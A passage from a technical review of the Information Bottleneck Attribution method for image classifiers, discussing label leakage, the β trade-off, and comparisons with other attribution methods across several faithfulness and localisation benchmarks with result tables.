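The rise may have another cause besides the removal of opposing evidence. The optimiser can adjust 401,408 values to reach one class, though selecting one class out of 1,000 takes only 10 bits. It can treat each of the 512 channels in a cell separately, so at a single spot on the engine it may keep the channels that favour "locomotive" and replace those that favour "car". The map doesn't show this because it adds the channels together. With enough such choices, a mask might make the network predict a class for which the photograph contains little evidence.

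Several parts of the method counteract this. A mask can weaken an activation but can't strengthen it, the noise differs at every draw, and every activation the mask keeps adds to the penalty. The blur also averages over roughly 12 cells, but that still leaves about 32,000 independent values.

Fitting masks for classes that are not in the picture would test this directly. If the optimiser could make ResNet-50 predict "teapot" as easily as "locomotive", we would learn little from an accuracy of 98.4% about the evidence for locomotives. Schulz and colleagues do not report such a test, so the rise in accuracy could come from removing real opposing evidence or from the mask steering the network towards the chosen class.

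Research on label leakage has found explanations that encode the answer in the choice of features. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) examines L2X, a method that trains one network to select pixels and a second to classify the image from those pixels alone. On MNIST, L2X reached 96% accuracy from a single pixel per image. The value of one pixel can't identify a handwritten digit that well. The first network had classified the digit itself and encoded its answer in the pixel's position, which the second network had learned to decode.

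The Readout Bottleneck resembles the half of L2X that selects features, since it also learns from a whole dataset and could learn to signal a class through the shape of its mask. But the classifier's weights stay fixed, so it can't learn to interpret such a signal. The readout network could only exploit responses the classifier already has. There is no sign that it does so on a large scale, since accuracy never rises above 76.1% even though the readout network receives the class scores as input.

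IBA probably avoids a related fault in L2X too. Jethani and colleagues show that methods like L2X omit features whose only role is to determine which other features matter. In patients with chest pain, for example, a blood value may determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is the better guide to the risk of death. L2X can leave out the blood value because its classifier learns to infer it from which scan the selector shows. IBA explains a fixed classifier, which still needs the blood value itself, so replacing that value with noise would tend to harm the prediction.

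The Per-Sample Bottleneck starts afresh for each image, so it can't develop a code shared between images, but it does receive the target class through its loss. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani and colleagues prove that when an explanation method receives the true label, the features it selects can predict that label better than the full input does. They call this leakage, and an accuracy of 98.4% against 76% is consistent with it. They tested seven class-dependent methods, though not IBA, on heart recordings, retinal images and hospital notes, and many of them selected features that predicted the label better than the full input did.

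They also prove that using the predicted class instead of the true label removes leakage of the true label on average, because the explanation then depends only on the input. The predicted class is therefore the safer target for a Per-Sample map meant to explain the network's behaviour, although the explanation can still make that class look more likely than it is.

A formal test for such effects comes from Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*. Let v be the set of selected features and a their values. An explanation is encoding if, for some selections that actually occur,

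P(y | the values are a, and the method selected v) ≠ P(y | the values are a)

Suppose a method shows a patient's height whenever pneumonia is likely and the patient's hair colour otherwise. Neither value is a sign of pneumonia, but a reader who knows the rule can make the diagnosis by seeing which one is shown.

The definition assumes that each feature is either selected or not, so an IBA map would first need a cut-off. A Per-Sample mask fitted to the true label would then very likely count as encoding, since the label helps to determine the mask. But the definition is broad enough to also include any mask that depends on discarded parts of the image that provide further information about the label. A mask that always keeps the same cells is free of encoding, but it could hardly explain individual photographs. How much information the selection adds about the label is therefore more important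 than whether it adds any. Puli and colleagues measure this as the mutual information between the selection and the label, given the selected values.

Common tests of explanations can miss encoding. ROAR and FRESH check whether the features left out of an explanation still predict the label, and Puli and colleagues construct an encoding explanation that gets a perfect result on both. EVAL-X, which Jethani and colleagues introduced in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, scores the selected values with a model trained on randomly masked inputs. Only explanations without encoding can get the best possible EVAL-X score, but below that score an encoding explanation can still outscore one without encoding. STRIPE-X, the test Puli and colleagues propose, always ranks explanations without encoding above those with it.

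### The trade-off weight

The size of the penalty explains most of the pattern in the accuracy table. Multiplying β by the reported information gives a penalty of 0.05 at β = 0.1/k, 0.25 at 1/k and 0.98 at 10/k. These are all below the cross-entropy of an even guess among 1,000 classes, which is ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9. Keeping as much information as the masks retain at 10/k would bring a penalty of 9.8 at 100/k and 98 at 1000/k, which is more than a correct prediction would reduce the cross-entropy compared with an even guess. The optimiser therefore discards evidence for the target class too at 100/k, and discards everything at 1000/k.

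Accuracy under Per-Sample masks drops to 96.3% at 0.1/k but returns to 100% at 1/k. Schulz and colleagues give no reason for this, so small differences between settings probably mean little. The maps are about equally good at 1/k and 10/k. On ResNet-50, the share of top-scoring pixels that fell inside the box people had drawn around the object was 60.6% at 1/k, 62.0% at 10/k and 57.4% at 100/k, when the number of top-scoring pixels equalled the size of the box.

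Kolchinsky and colleagues argue that when the image determines the label, changing β can't produce a gradual series of compromises between prediction and compression, because a copy of the label is optimal for every β between 0 and 1. Across the whole range of β in their MNIST experiment, the representation was either uncompressed, kept only the digit's class, or kept no information.

They also conclude that, for such data, every level of compression has an uninteresting optimum, which sends the label with some probability and otherwise sends a constant. They add that in a network that classifies every such example correctly, every layer holds full information about the label, so the layers can differ only in how far they compress the input.

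The proofs assume a distribution over images and labels, and an optimum among all possible bottleneck variables. Neither assumption holds for a Per-Sample mask. It is fitted to a single image, whose label doesn't vary, so I(Y;Z) is zero for any Z and there is no trade-off to trace. The mask also can't pass on the label alone, because it can only mix existing activations with noise.

β controls IBA's masks gradually, unlike those of an unrestricted bottleneck. The range from 0.1/k to 1000/k corresponds to β between 0.00000025 and 0.0025. Over that range, IBA's masks go from about half a nat per activation to nothing. An unrestricted bottleneck would keep a copied label throughout, because the label contains at most 6.9 nats and its penalty is only 0.017 even at the largest β.

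The Readout Bottleneck is closer to the setting of the proofs, since it trains on a dataset in which every image has one label, but they still don't cover it because its mask is restricted and its classifier is fixed. Kolchinsky and colleagues show that a bottleneck variable can be optimal for the objective without being meaningful. When they squared the compression term to obtain intermediate solutions, one solution grouped eight digits together and separated only 1 and 7, and other runs grouped the digits differently. Similarly, a low loss in either form of IBA doesn't show that the mask has found evidence a person would recognise.

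### Why bits depend on the noise

As λ approaches 1, the term −ln(1 − λ) grows without limit, adding one bit to an activation's score each time the remaining noise halves. For an activation at its mean, the score rises from 5.9 bits at λ = 0.99 to 9.2 at 0.999 and 12.6 at 0.9999. In all three cases the noise is at most 1% of the activation's usual spread, and the difference will hardly affect the later layers. The extra bits mean only that Z determines the activation to more decimal places.

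In the accuracy table, the Per-Sample masks at β = 0.01/k pass on 3.174 nats per activation, more than the 2.500 passed on by the untrained bottleneck. This is probably because, with almost no penalty, the optimiser can push some mask values even closer to 1 than their starting point of 0.993, and each further step adds information that the prediction doesn't need.

Schulz and colleagues present bits as an absolute scale for comparing regions, images and models. Comparisons within one map are as reliable as the bound. Comparisons between models also require the same noise, because μ and σ depend on which images the user chooses. Suppose someone measured them only on photographs of trains, and σ halved while μ stayed the same. An activation that was two standard deviations from the mean would then be four away, and at λ = 0.5 its score would rise from 1.18 bits to 3.34.

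### Layer, smoothing and repeated runs

ResNet-50 has grids of 56 × 56, 28 × 28, 14 × 14 and 7 × 7 cells at the ends of its four blocks, so each cell stands for a square 4, 8, 16 or 32 pixels wide. Deeper cells also have wider windows, so a score of zero supports weaker conclusions about pixels. Cells in earlier layers have narrower windows, but their scores in bits are less reliable because neighbouring values near the input largely repeat one another.

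Smoothing prevents the grid of dots and also reduces overfitting to small areas, as Schulz and colleagues found with a blur of two cells instead of the usual one. But it also creates a halo of cells that can receive a positive score merely because they are next to an important region. With a blur of one cell, a single parameter at its maximum, surrounded by parameters at their minimum, gives a mask value of only about 0.16 in its own cell and 0.10 in the cells beside it.

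Schulz and colleagues don't measure how much maps of the same photograph vary between runs. Fixing the random seed makes a map reproducible but not more reliable, since another seed might have produced a different map. Running the optimisation several times with different seeds shows which scores are stable. If a region scores high in some runs and near zero in others, the network can use it but doesn't need it, as with the second locomotive.

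## Comparison with gradient and perturbation methods

### What each method computes

A gradient measures only how sensitive the network's output is to a small change in each pixel. Calculating it doesn't remove anything from the photograph, so it doesn't show what the network would do without the engine.

Integrated gradients average slopes along a path from a black image to the photograph, so the scores also depend on how the network responds to the darkened images in between. Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, demonstrate this with a function of two inputs. They move a small bump in the function around a circle, far from the point they want to explain. The scores for that point change substantially when the bump crosses the straight line from the baseline, although the function near the point has not changed. IBA has no such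 path. Its optimiser tries several masks, but the scores depend only on the last one.

Occlusion measures a finite change in the network's output instead of a slope. Masking non-overlapping 8 × 8 patches of a 224 × 224 photograph one at a time takes 784 forward passes.

Extremal perturbations, the 2019 form of learned masking, look for the region of a fixed area that gives the highest class score. A single mask separates pixels into kept and discarded but doesn't rank them. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) gets a ranking by adding up masks that cover 2.5%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the image. The user chooses these areas in advance, so a 10% mask covers 10% of the image even if the network needs only 2%. IBA instead penalizes information, so the amount that gets through can vary between images.

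The closest relative of IBA is a rate-distortion method. Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, call a set of input features relevant if the expected class score stays nearly constant when the remaining features take random values. *Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe* (2021) gives the objective, which in the notation used for IBA is to minimise

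E[(f(x) − f(Z))²] + β Σ λ_i

Here f is the class score, Z is the partly randomised input, and λ_i is the mask value of pixel i. The first term is the distortion, and the sum of the mask values is the size of the mask.

This distortion counts changes in both directions, so a mask that raises the locomotive score from 60% to 99% is penalized as much as one that lowers it by the same amount. IBA's cross-entropy loss falls when the score rises, which is why accuracy can increase under its masks.

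The rate-distortion method applies the same penalty for keeping any pixel, whether it shows blank sky or the engine, while IBA applies a larger penalty for keeping activations far from their mean. If an ordinary and an unusual activation support the prediction equally, the optimiser reduces IBA's penalty more by discarding the unusual one.

Penalising the sum of mask values lets the optimiser dim the whole image instead of selecting parts of it, as Formby, Wang and Smith (2026) describe in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*. A mask of 0.5 everywhere receives the same penalty as one that keeps half the pixels intact. IBA also allows half-strength masks, and even penalises them only lightly, but it fills the missing half with noise and its score measures the information that remains.

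Masking pixels also changes what every layer of the network processes, and the boundary of a masked area can look like the edge of an object. IBA adds noise only after the early layers have processed the original image.

None of these searches is guaranteed to find the smallest sufficient region. Macdonald and colleagues prove that finding small sets of relevant features is complete for NP^PP, a class of problems that includes all of NP, and that even a rough approximation is NP-hard. They therefore use a heuristic to solve a relaxed version of the problem, and IBA's 10 optimisation steps are also a heuristic.

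### Two redundant inputs

Suppose a model needs only one of two locomotives to recognise the scene. A simple version is a logical OR of two inputs,

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂,

which equals 1 if either input is 1 and 0 if both are 0. Let both inputs be 1.

At (1, 1), the slope with respect to x₁ is 1 − x₂ = 0, and the slope with respect to x₂ is also zero. Occlusion also gives both inputs a score of zero, because the output is still 1 when either one is removed. Integrated gradients average the slope along the line from (0, 0), where it is 1, to (1, 1), where it is zero. The average is ½, so each input gets half the credit.

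A learned mask replaces each input x with λx + (1 − λ)ε, where ε is noise. If each input is equally likely to be 0 or 1, its mean and standard deviation are both ½, and the noise has the same mean and standard deviation. The expected output then falls short of 1 by (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂)/4, where λ₁ and λ₂ are the mask values for the two inputs. The optimiser minimises this shortfall plus a penalty.

With the penalty β(λ₁ + λ₂) and β = 0.1, discarding both inputs gives a loss of 0.25, keeping both gives 0.20 and keeping one gives 0.10. No intermediate mask gives a lower loss, so the optimiser keeps one input, chosen arbitrarily, and discards the other.

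IBA's information penalty leads to a different result at the same β. The loss is lowest, at 0.144, when both mask values are about 0.40, while the best mask that uses only one input has a loss of 0.167. The penalty rises slowly when a mask value λ is small and without limit as λ approaches 1, so two weak signals add less to the loss than one strong signal.

| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
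| Gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | ½ | ½ |
| Mask with size penalty | 1 | 0 (or the reverse) |
| Mask with information penalty | 0.40 bits | 0.40 bits |

IBA doesn't always divide attribution between two inputs when either is enough for the prediction. Suppose the output jumps from 0 to 1 when either input exceeds ½, and the prediction term is the probability of a wrong output. At β = 0.1, the best mask keeps one input at about 0.65 and discards almost all of the other. At β = 0.3, it keeps both at about 0.25. For a photograph of two locomotives, IBA may therefore mark only one or mark both faintly, depending on the penalty and on how sharply the classifier responds.

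The same problem affects tests of attribution methods. A test that deletes one feature at a time would give both inputs an importance of zero. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) acknowledges that such tests assume the model processes each feature independently, which real models may not do.

### Randomising the network's weights

A map that explains a network should change when the network changes. The weight-randomisation test, which Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018, replaces the weights with random numbers layer by layer, from the last to the first. At each stage, the tester computes a new map and compares it with the original.

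Schulz and colleagues ran this test on 200 ImageNet photographs and measured similarity with SSIM, which is 1 for identical images. Randomising only the final layer lowered the average similarity by about 0.4 for IBA and by more than 0.4 for integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. Maps from guided backpropagation and LRP stayed similar even when much of the network was random, so they can't be faithful explanations of what the network had learned. But passing the test doesn't show that a method is good, because a program that drew a new random map every time would also pass.

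Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, ran a variant that compares the ranking of pixels before and after randomisation, where a correlation of zero means the rankings are unrelated. IBA's correlation was −0.07 on ResNet-50, but −0.30 on both VGG-16 and ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network. On those two networks, regions that scored high before randomisation tended to score low afterwards, which Møller and colleagues don't explain. The maps changed a great deal, but their rankings remained weakly related to the originals.

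### Sensitivity-n

Sensitivity-n, from Ancona and colleagues, tests whether the scores of a group of pixels predict the effect of removing the group. The tester picks a random set T of n pixels, sets them to zero and records how far the class score S falls. After repeating this for many sets, the tester computes the correlation

corr( Σ_{i∈T} a_i , S(x) − S(x without T) )

where a_i is the attribution score of pixel i. The size of the scores matters here, whereas the removal tests described below use only their order.

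Schulz and colleagues used 1,000 images and 100 random sets for each n, with n ranging from one pixel to 80% of the image. When they removed scattered single pixels, every method scored in the lowest tenth of the scale, so the test barely distinguished them. Murphy and Shrestha found similarly low values on ResNet-50, with 0.02 for integrated gradients and about zero for the plain gradient.

Removing 8 × 8 tiles instead raised the correlations to about 0.3. Occlusion with patches of the same size had a perfect correlation when only one tile was missing, because its score is the drop that the test measures. IBA with β = 10/k did best on both networks once the test removed more than about 2,000 of the 50,176 pixels. A correlation of 0.3 is still weak, and one reason may be that the effects of removing pixels from a deep network's input aren't additive. In the OR example, removing either input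 has no effect, but removing both changes the output from 1 to 0.

### Tile removal and bounding boxes

The degradation test divides the image into tiles and ranks them by their total attribution. It then replaces the tiles one by one with a constant value and records the class probability. The probability should fall quickly when the most relevant tiles are replaced first (MoRF) and stay high for as long as possible when the least relevant tiles are replaced first (LeRF).

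Schulz and colleagues combine the two curves into one number, the area between them. They first rescale the probability p as

s = (p − b)/(t₁ − b)

where t₁ is the network's average top probability on intact images and b is its average output on fully degraded ones. A random ranking scores zero, since both orders then do the same damage on average.

Using both orders makes it harder for a method to score well by accident. A method can do well on MoRF alone by finding tiles that disrupt the network without containing anything meaningful. LeRF scores are higher when a method finds a region that is sufficient for the prediction, which is also IBA's objective.

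A correct map can still score poorly. Suppose an image has four tiles, A and B with a locomotive each and two with background, and the network needs only one locomotive. If a map ranks A first and B last, the prediction survives until the last tile is removed, whether tiles are removed from the top or the bottom of the ranking. The area between the curves is therefore zero, even though A is sufficient. Ranking A first and B second gives an area of 0.5.

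The bounding-box test measures how well the map locates the object. If the box that people drew around an object contains n pixels, the score is the share of the map's n highest-ranked pixels that lie inside it. Schulz and colleagues used 11,849 ImageNet validation images whose boxes cover less than a third of the picture.

The table gives the paper's results for IBA and some of the other methods it tested. Guided Grad-CAM combines Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation, and the LRP row shows the variant that scored best on the bounding-box test.

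| Method | ResNet-50, 8×8 tiles | ResNet-50, 14×14 tiles | ResNet-50, boxes | VGG-16, 8×8 tiles | VGG-16, 14×14 tiles | VGG-16, boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.167 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.167 |
| Gradient | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.259 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.276 |
| Occlusion, 8×8 | 0.162 | 0.130 | 0.296 | 0.267 | 0.258 | 0.312 |
| Occlusion, 14×14 | 0.228 | 0.231 | 0.341 | 0.402 | 0.404 | 0.358 |
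| Integrated gradients | 0.401 | 0.424 | 0.372 | 0.420 | 0.453 | 0.396 |
| LRP | – | – | – | 0.462 | 0.467 | 0.441 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.536 | 0.541 | 0.465 | 0.510 | 0.517 | 0.399 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.565 | 0.577 | 0.468 | 0.555 | 0.576 | 0.419 |
| IBA, β = 1/k | 0.573 | 0.573 | 0.606 | 0.581 | 0.583 | 0.566 |
| IBA, β = 10/k | 0.572 | 0.571 | 0.620 | 0.582 | 0.585 | 0.593 |
| IBA, β = 100/k | 0.534 | 0.535 | 0.574 | 0.542 | 0.545 | 0.568 |
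| IBA, Readout | 0.536 | 0.536 | 0.484 | 0.490 | 0.536 | 0.437 |

IBA comes first in five of the six columns. On ResNet-50 with 14 × 14 tiles, Guided Grad-CAM is ahead by 0.577 to 0.573.

IBA's lead over Guided Grad-CAM in the tile-removal test is too small to settle which method is better. It is only 0.027 on VGG-16 and 0.008 on ResNet-50, and a single setting can change a score by more than that. Enlarging the occlusion patch from 8 × 8 to 14 × 14 raised occlusion's score on VGG-16 from 0.267 to 0.402, and at β = 100/k IBA falls below Guided Grad-CAM in all four tile columns. Schulz and colleagues searched for IBA's settings on this same test, using a grid of 3,024 possible combinations, while most other methods ran with their authors' default settings. The ranking might change if every method received the same search, though tuning alone is less likely to explain IBA's large lead over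 integrated gradients and the plain gradient.

IBA's lead on bounding boxes is much larger, at 0.152 on both networks, and Schulz and colleagues did not choose its settings for this test. They even added a second variant of LRP, a rival method, because it did better on boxes. IBA is therefore clearly good at locating objects. The test doesn't show whether IBA is also more faithful, because it penalises a map for marking the rails even if the network relies on them.

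The ranking of methods also depends on the test's scoring rule. Schulz and colleagues also tried dividing the total attribution inside the bounding box by the total in the whole image. By this measure, the plain gradient came first on ResNet-50, because a few pixels with extreme scores can dominate the sum. They rejected the measure as not robust.

Agreement with bounding boxes doesn't show that a heatmap is useful to people either. Nguyen and colleagues asked 320 lay users to judge whether a classifier's label for an image was right. Some users saw only the label and the classifier's confidence, while others also saw a heatmap or three similar training images. On ImageNet, including altered images made to fool the classifier, users were right 72.4% of the time without an explanation, 72.6% with Grad-CAM, 73.9% with extremal perturbations and 76.1% with the three training images.

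In a study by Nguyen and colleagues, one group of users saw heatmaps from a program that finds the most conspicuous object in a picture without using the classifier. Their accuracy was 72.1%, which did not differ significantly from that of users who saw Grad-CAM or extremal perturbation heatmaps. Such a program could do well on a bounding-box test while explaining nothing about the network. Three common box-based measures correlated poorly with how well people and the classifier did together. The study did not test IBA, so IBA's maps may help people more or less than the heatmaps it tested.

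### Insertion and deletion

Insertion and deletion tests change an image pixel by pixel, starting with the highest-scoring pixels. Deletion sets them to zero, while insertion restores them in a blurred copy of the image. The tester plots the class probability against the share of pixels changed and measures the area under the curve. A good map gives a small area for deletion and a large one for insertion.

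*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), which introduced a successor to IBA, reports that the original method had an insertion area of 0.713 and a deletion area of 0.090 on ImageNet. Grad-CAM had 0.703 and 0.133, extremal perturbations had 0.676 and 0.135, and integrated gradients had 0.358 and 0.210. IBA thus kept its lead over these three methods on a test that its inventors had not used for tuning.

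Deletion can lower the class score merely because the damaged image is unlike the network's training images. *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (2025) therefore treats insertion as the main measure. Insertion reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since a sharp patch on a blurred background is also unusual.

The replacement value also affects the scores. Møller and colleagues repeated their test on ConvNeXt with noise, zeros and blur as replacements, using the insertion area minus the deletion area as the score. Integrated gradients scored 0.138, 0.191 and 0.160 respectively, and their own method scored 0.429, 0.466 and 0.261. The three methods they compared ranked in the same order each time. Rankings may therefore be more stable than the scores, although three methods on one network are a small sample.

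### Retraining and the shape of the hole

Remove-and-retrain (ROAR), which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2018, avoids testing a network on images unlike those it was trained on. The tester removes the highest-scoring pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. If the accuracy falls sharply, the removed pixels contained information that the remaining ones can't replace. ROAR requires a full training run for each attribution method and each share of removed pixels. It also measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, which may differ from what the original network used. For example, if the original network recognised trains by the rails, a new network trained on images without rails can learn to recognise the engine.

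Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found another problem with retraining. Suppose a classifier has to tell whether an object is on the left or the right, and a good attribution method marks the object. Removing the marked pixels leaves a hole where the object was. The retrained network can infer the answer from the position of the hole, so its accuracy stays high and the method scores poorly.

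They separate this effect with an identity from information theory. Let Y be the label, M the pattern of removed pixels and x′ the image after removal:

I(x′;Y) = I(x′;Y|M) + I(M;Y) − I(M;Y|x′)

The left side determines how accurate the retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test should measure. The second is the information in the shape of the hole. The third would cancel the second if x′ contained no information about M, but it is zero if the removed pixels all have a conspicuous colour, because x′ then determines M. IBA would probably suffer from this effect because its maps tend to cover an object as one connected region, so the hole may have the outline of the object, for example a locomotive.

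Remove-and-debias (ROAD), a test proposed by Rong and colleagues, fills each missing pixel with a value estimated from its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the removal hard to detect. They found that this let them skip the retraining without significantly changing the results, saving up to 99% of the computation. The two removal orders also agree more often. *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026) applied ROAD to nine attribution methods on satellite images of burn scars and obtained exactly the same ranking in both orders. The paper also warns that ROAD reduces the artefacts of removal without eliminating them.

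Smooth maps may still have an unfair advantage. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) tests the effect of blurring a finished map or replacing each score with the highest one nearby. Neither change uses the network, so neither can add information about it. Yet both lowered the average accuracy under ROAD in most comparisons, which counts as a better result when the highest-scoring pixels are removed first. IBA blurs its mask and enlarges a 28 × 28 grid to the size of the photograph, so smoothness could account for part of a good ROAD score. The ROAD comparison on satellite images did not include IBA, and Schulz and colleagues did not run ROAR.

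### Does the ranking hold in later comparisons?

Recent comparisons often leave IBA out. Murphy and Shrestha compare only gradient and path methods on ResNet-50, and Formby and colleagues compare their masks with Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and occlusion. The most useful independent evidence comes from Møller and colleagues, who tested the Per-Sample Bottleneck on three convolutional networks with 1,000 ImageNet images.

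Møller and colleagues include RISE in their comparison, a 2018 perturbation method missing from the original IBA benchmarks. RISE covers random parts of the image many times and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that left the class score high. They also introduce Ra-NEM, in which a second network predicts the attribution map, as in the Readout Bottleneck. NEMt is an earlier mask predictor from the same family. The table gives the insertion area minus the deletion area, with an average over the three networks.

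| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ConvNeXt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.607 | 0.395 | 0.468 | 0.490 |
| IBA | 0.531 | 0.522 | 0.311 | 0.455 |
| RISE | 0.568 | 0.532 | 0.253 | 0.451 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.484 | 0.502 | 0.321 | 0.436 |
| NEMt | 0.505 | 0.304 | 0.440 | 0.416 |
| Learned pixel mask, 10% area | 0.436 | 0.474 | 0.251 | 0.387 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.397 | 0.313 | 0.332 | 0.347 |
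| Gradient | 0.396 | 0.296 | 0.158 | 0.283 |

On the two networks from the original paper, most of the 2020 ranking holds. IBA is still well ahead of integrated gradients and the plain gradient, and somewhat ahead of Grad-CAM++, a later version of Grad-CAM. But it no longer comes first. RISE beats it by 0.037 on ResNet-50 and 0.010 on VGG-16. Møller and colleagues report significance tests only against Ra-NEM, so the smaller of these gaps may be due to chance. RISE takes about 79 times as long as IBA on ResNet-50.

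IBA does less well on ConvNeXt, where integrated gradients and Grad-CAM++ both outscore it. Møller and colleagues suspect that smoothing is responsible. Smooth masks may suit VGG-16 and ResNet-50 better than ConvNeXt, which begins by cutting the image into patches. Consistent with this explanation, RISE and the learned pixel mask also produce smooth maps and do even worse on ConvNeXt. Alternatively, IBA's usual settings may not suit ConvNeXt, since Schulz and colleagues chose them for the other two networks. A new search for the layer, blur and β on ConvNeXt would help separate the two explanations.

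Some comparisons in the table are uneven. Møller and colleagues trained Ra-NEM to optimise the insertion and deletion curves, so its high scores partly reflect training for the test. Such training doesn't guarantee a high score, since Ra-NEM came fifth on VGG-16. The test puts the learned pixel mask at a disadvantage because it depends on a ranking of pixels, and the mask, with its area fixed at 10%, selects a set of pixels without ranking them properly. Møller and colleagues acknowledge that this may bias the comparison.

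Absolute scores aren't comparable between papers. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation*, the insertion area of integrated gradients exceeds its deletion area by 0.148, while the difference is at least 0.313 on each of the three networks that Møller and colleagues tested. The networks or the test procedure must differ between the two papers, so a score of 0.53 for IBA is useful mainly for comparison with other scores in the same table.

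Insertion and deletion also use only the ranking of the pixels, so doubling or squaring every score in an IBA map wouldn't change the result. A good result therefore doesn't support the claim that a region with 6 bits provides twice as much information as one with 3. Checking more than the ranking requires a network whose correct attributions are known. *AttributionLab* (2023) uses such networks and finds that IBA identifies the features that support a prediction but can't show those that count against it.

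## Tests with a known answer and the evidence that masks leave out

To know the correct attributions in advance, a tester can try designing images in which, for example, only a square or a circle determines the label. The tester then trains a network on them and treats the shape as the correct answer. But the network may learn to rely on something else. *AttributionLab* shows this with two training images, one per class, that each contain an object in the centre and another near the edge. The network classified both images correctly, and still did so when given only the objects near the edge. With only the central objects, its accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing. An attribution map that ignored the central object would therefore be correct, but a tester who expected the network to use that object would mark the map wrong.

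Adding meaningless content to an image doesn't solve the problem either. In *Rethinking Feature Attribution for Neural Network Explanation*, Khakzar (2023) points out that random pixels can change a network's output even though they contain no information about the label, because the network has never seen anything like them. The tester therefore has to control how the network responds as well as what the image contains, either by generating image features with the help of a trained network or by building the network by hand.

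### Features generated by the network

In *Do Explanations Explain?*, Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022) start with an image of random noise and a classifier trained on ImageNet. They keep the classifier's weights fixed and optimise the pixels of one patch until the classifier gives a high score to a chosen class, such as "locomotive". They move the patch around during the optimisation so that its effect doesn't depend on its position.

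Further loss terms control what the patch does to other classes. The null-feature test uses a patch A that supports class a, and a patch N that supports another class b but has no effect on a. If S_a is the score of class a, the loss for N is

L_b(N) + [S_a(A, N) − S_a(A)]² + [S_a(N) − S_a(∅)]²

The round brackets list the patches in the image, and ∅ means noise alone. The first term makes N evidence for b. The other two penalise any change N causes in the score of a, with and without A in the image. If both penalties are zero, N contributes nothing to a, and an attribution map for a should leave N blank.

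Two more tests check whether the map changes with the class. In the first, the image contains one patch for class a and one for class b, and the map should move from one patch to the other when the user asks about the other class. The overlap between the maps for a and b is 0 if the map moves completely and 1 if it stays the same. In the second, the image contains only a patch for a, which has no effect on b. This test measures the correlation, across images, between how strongly the map for a and the map for b mark the patch.

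The last test, for redundancy, uses two patches for the same class, optimised so that removing only one leaves the score unchanged. A good method should credit both patches, so the test measures the correlation between their attributions across images. In the table, lower values are better in the first three columns and higher values are better in the last. DeepSHAP is a fast approximation to Shapley values that works backwards through the network.

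| Method | Null feature | Two patches, two classes | One patch, two classes | Redundant patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.135 | 0.176 | 0.050 | 0.243 |
| IBA | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.295 | −0.223 |
| Extremal perturbations | 0.047 | 0.039 | 0.759 | −0.680 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.452 | 0.469 | 0.845 | −0.571 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.534 | 0.344 | 0.759 | 0.212 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.704 | 0.555 | 0.979 | 0.703 |
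| Gradient | 0.835 | 0.469 | 0.684 | 0.310 |
| DeepSHAP | 1.03 | 0.507 | 0.934 | 0.221 |

IBA does well on the first two tests, as do Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations. Khakzar and colleagues describe the null-feature value as the share of all attribution that falls on N. But DeepSHAP's value of 1.03 would be odd for a share, and may mean that N received about as much attribution as A. If so, IBA gave N about a fifth as much as A.

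The test with one patch and two classes is harder. Grad-CAM does not highlight the patch when explaining class b, but extremal perturbations highlight it for both classes. IBA's result is between these two, and Khakzar and colleagues count it as a failure too. They suspect that all methods based on removal highlight the only predictive feature in an image, even if it predicts a class other than the one being explained.

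IBA's mask may have steered the network towards b by keeping only the channels in the patch that favour b. The test measures only which regions the maps highlight, so checking this would require measuring the probability of b under the fitted mask. A user who asks for the evidence for "teapot" in a photograph of a locomotive may get a map that highlights the locomotive.

The redundancy test agrees with the earlier OR example, in which a mask could drop one of two sufficient inputs. IBA's correlation is −0.223, so when one patch gets more attribution than usual, the other tends to get less. Extremal perturbations favour one patch more strongly, perhaps partly because their mask has a fixed area, and any area used for one patch is unavailable for the other. A high correlation can also come from marking patches indiscriminately. This probably explains why guided backpropagation has the highest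 correlation, since it also marks patches that have no effect.

IBA's results in the table come from the last of the four blocks in a ResNet. Its null-feature values were 0.315, 0.311, 0.201 and 0.211 from the first block to the last, and Khakzar and colleagues advise using deep layers. The second block has the 28 × 28 grid that Schulz and colleagues chose for IBA, so their sharper maps probably mark more irrelevant regions. But the last block did worse than the third in the test with one patch and two classes, where IBA scored 0.158 at the third block and 0.295 at the fourth.

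Khakzar notes that such tests can show that a method violates a principle but can't prove that it always follows one. They also depend on the optimiser, since a loss term can shrink *N*'s effect on *a* without making it exactly zero. *AttributionLab* adds that the generated patches are unlike real photographs, and that nobody knows which of their pixels contribute.

### A network built by hand

*AttributionLab* removes this uncertainty by setting every weight by hand. Its main network finds the dominant colour in an image with four coloured patches on a very dark grey background. Only about half the pixels in a patch have the patch's colour, and the rest match the background.

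The network first compares each pixel with a list of colours. Small groups of ReLU units output 1 if the red, green or blue value matches the target and 0 otherwise. If m_R, m_G and m_B are these outputs, then

C = ReLU(m_R + m_G + m_B − 2)

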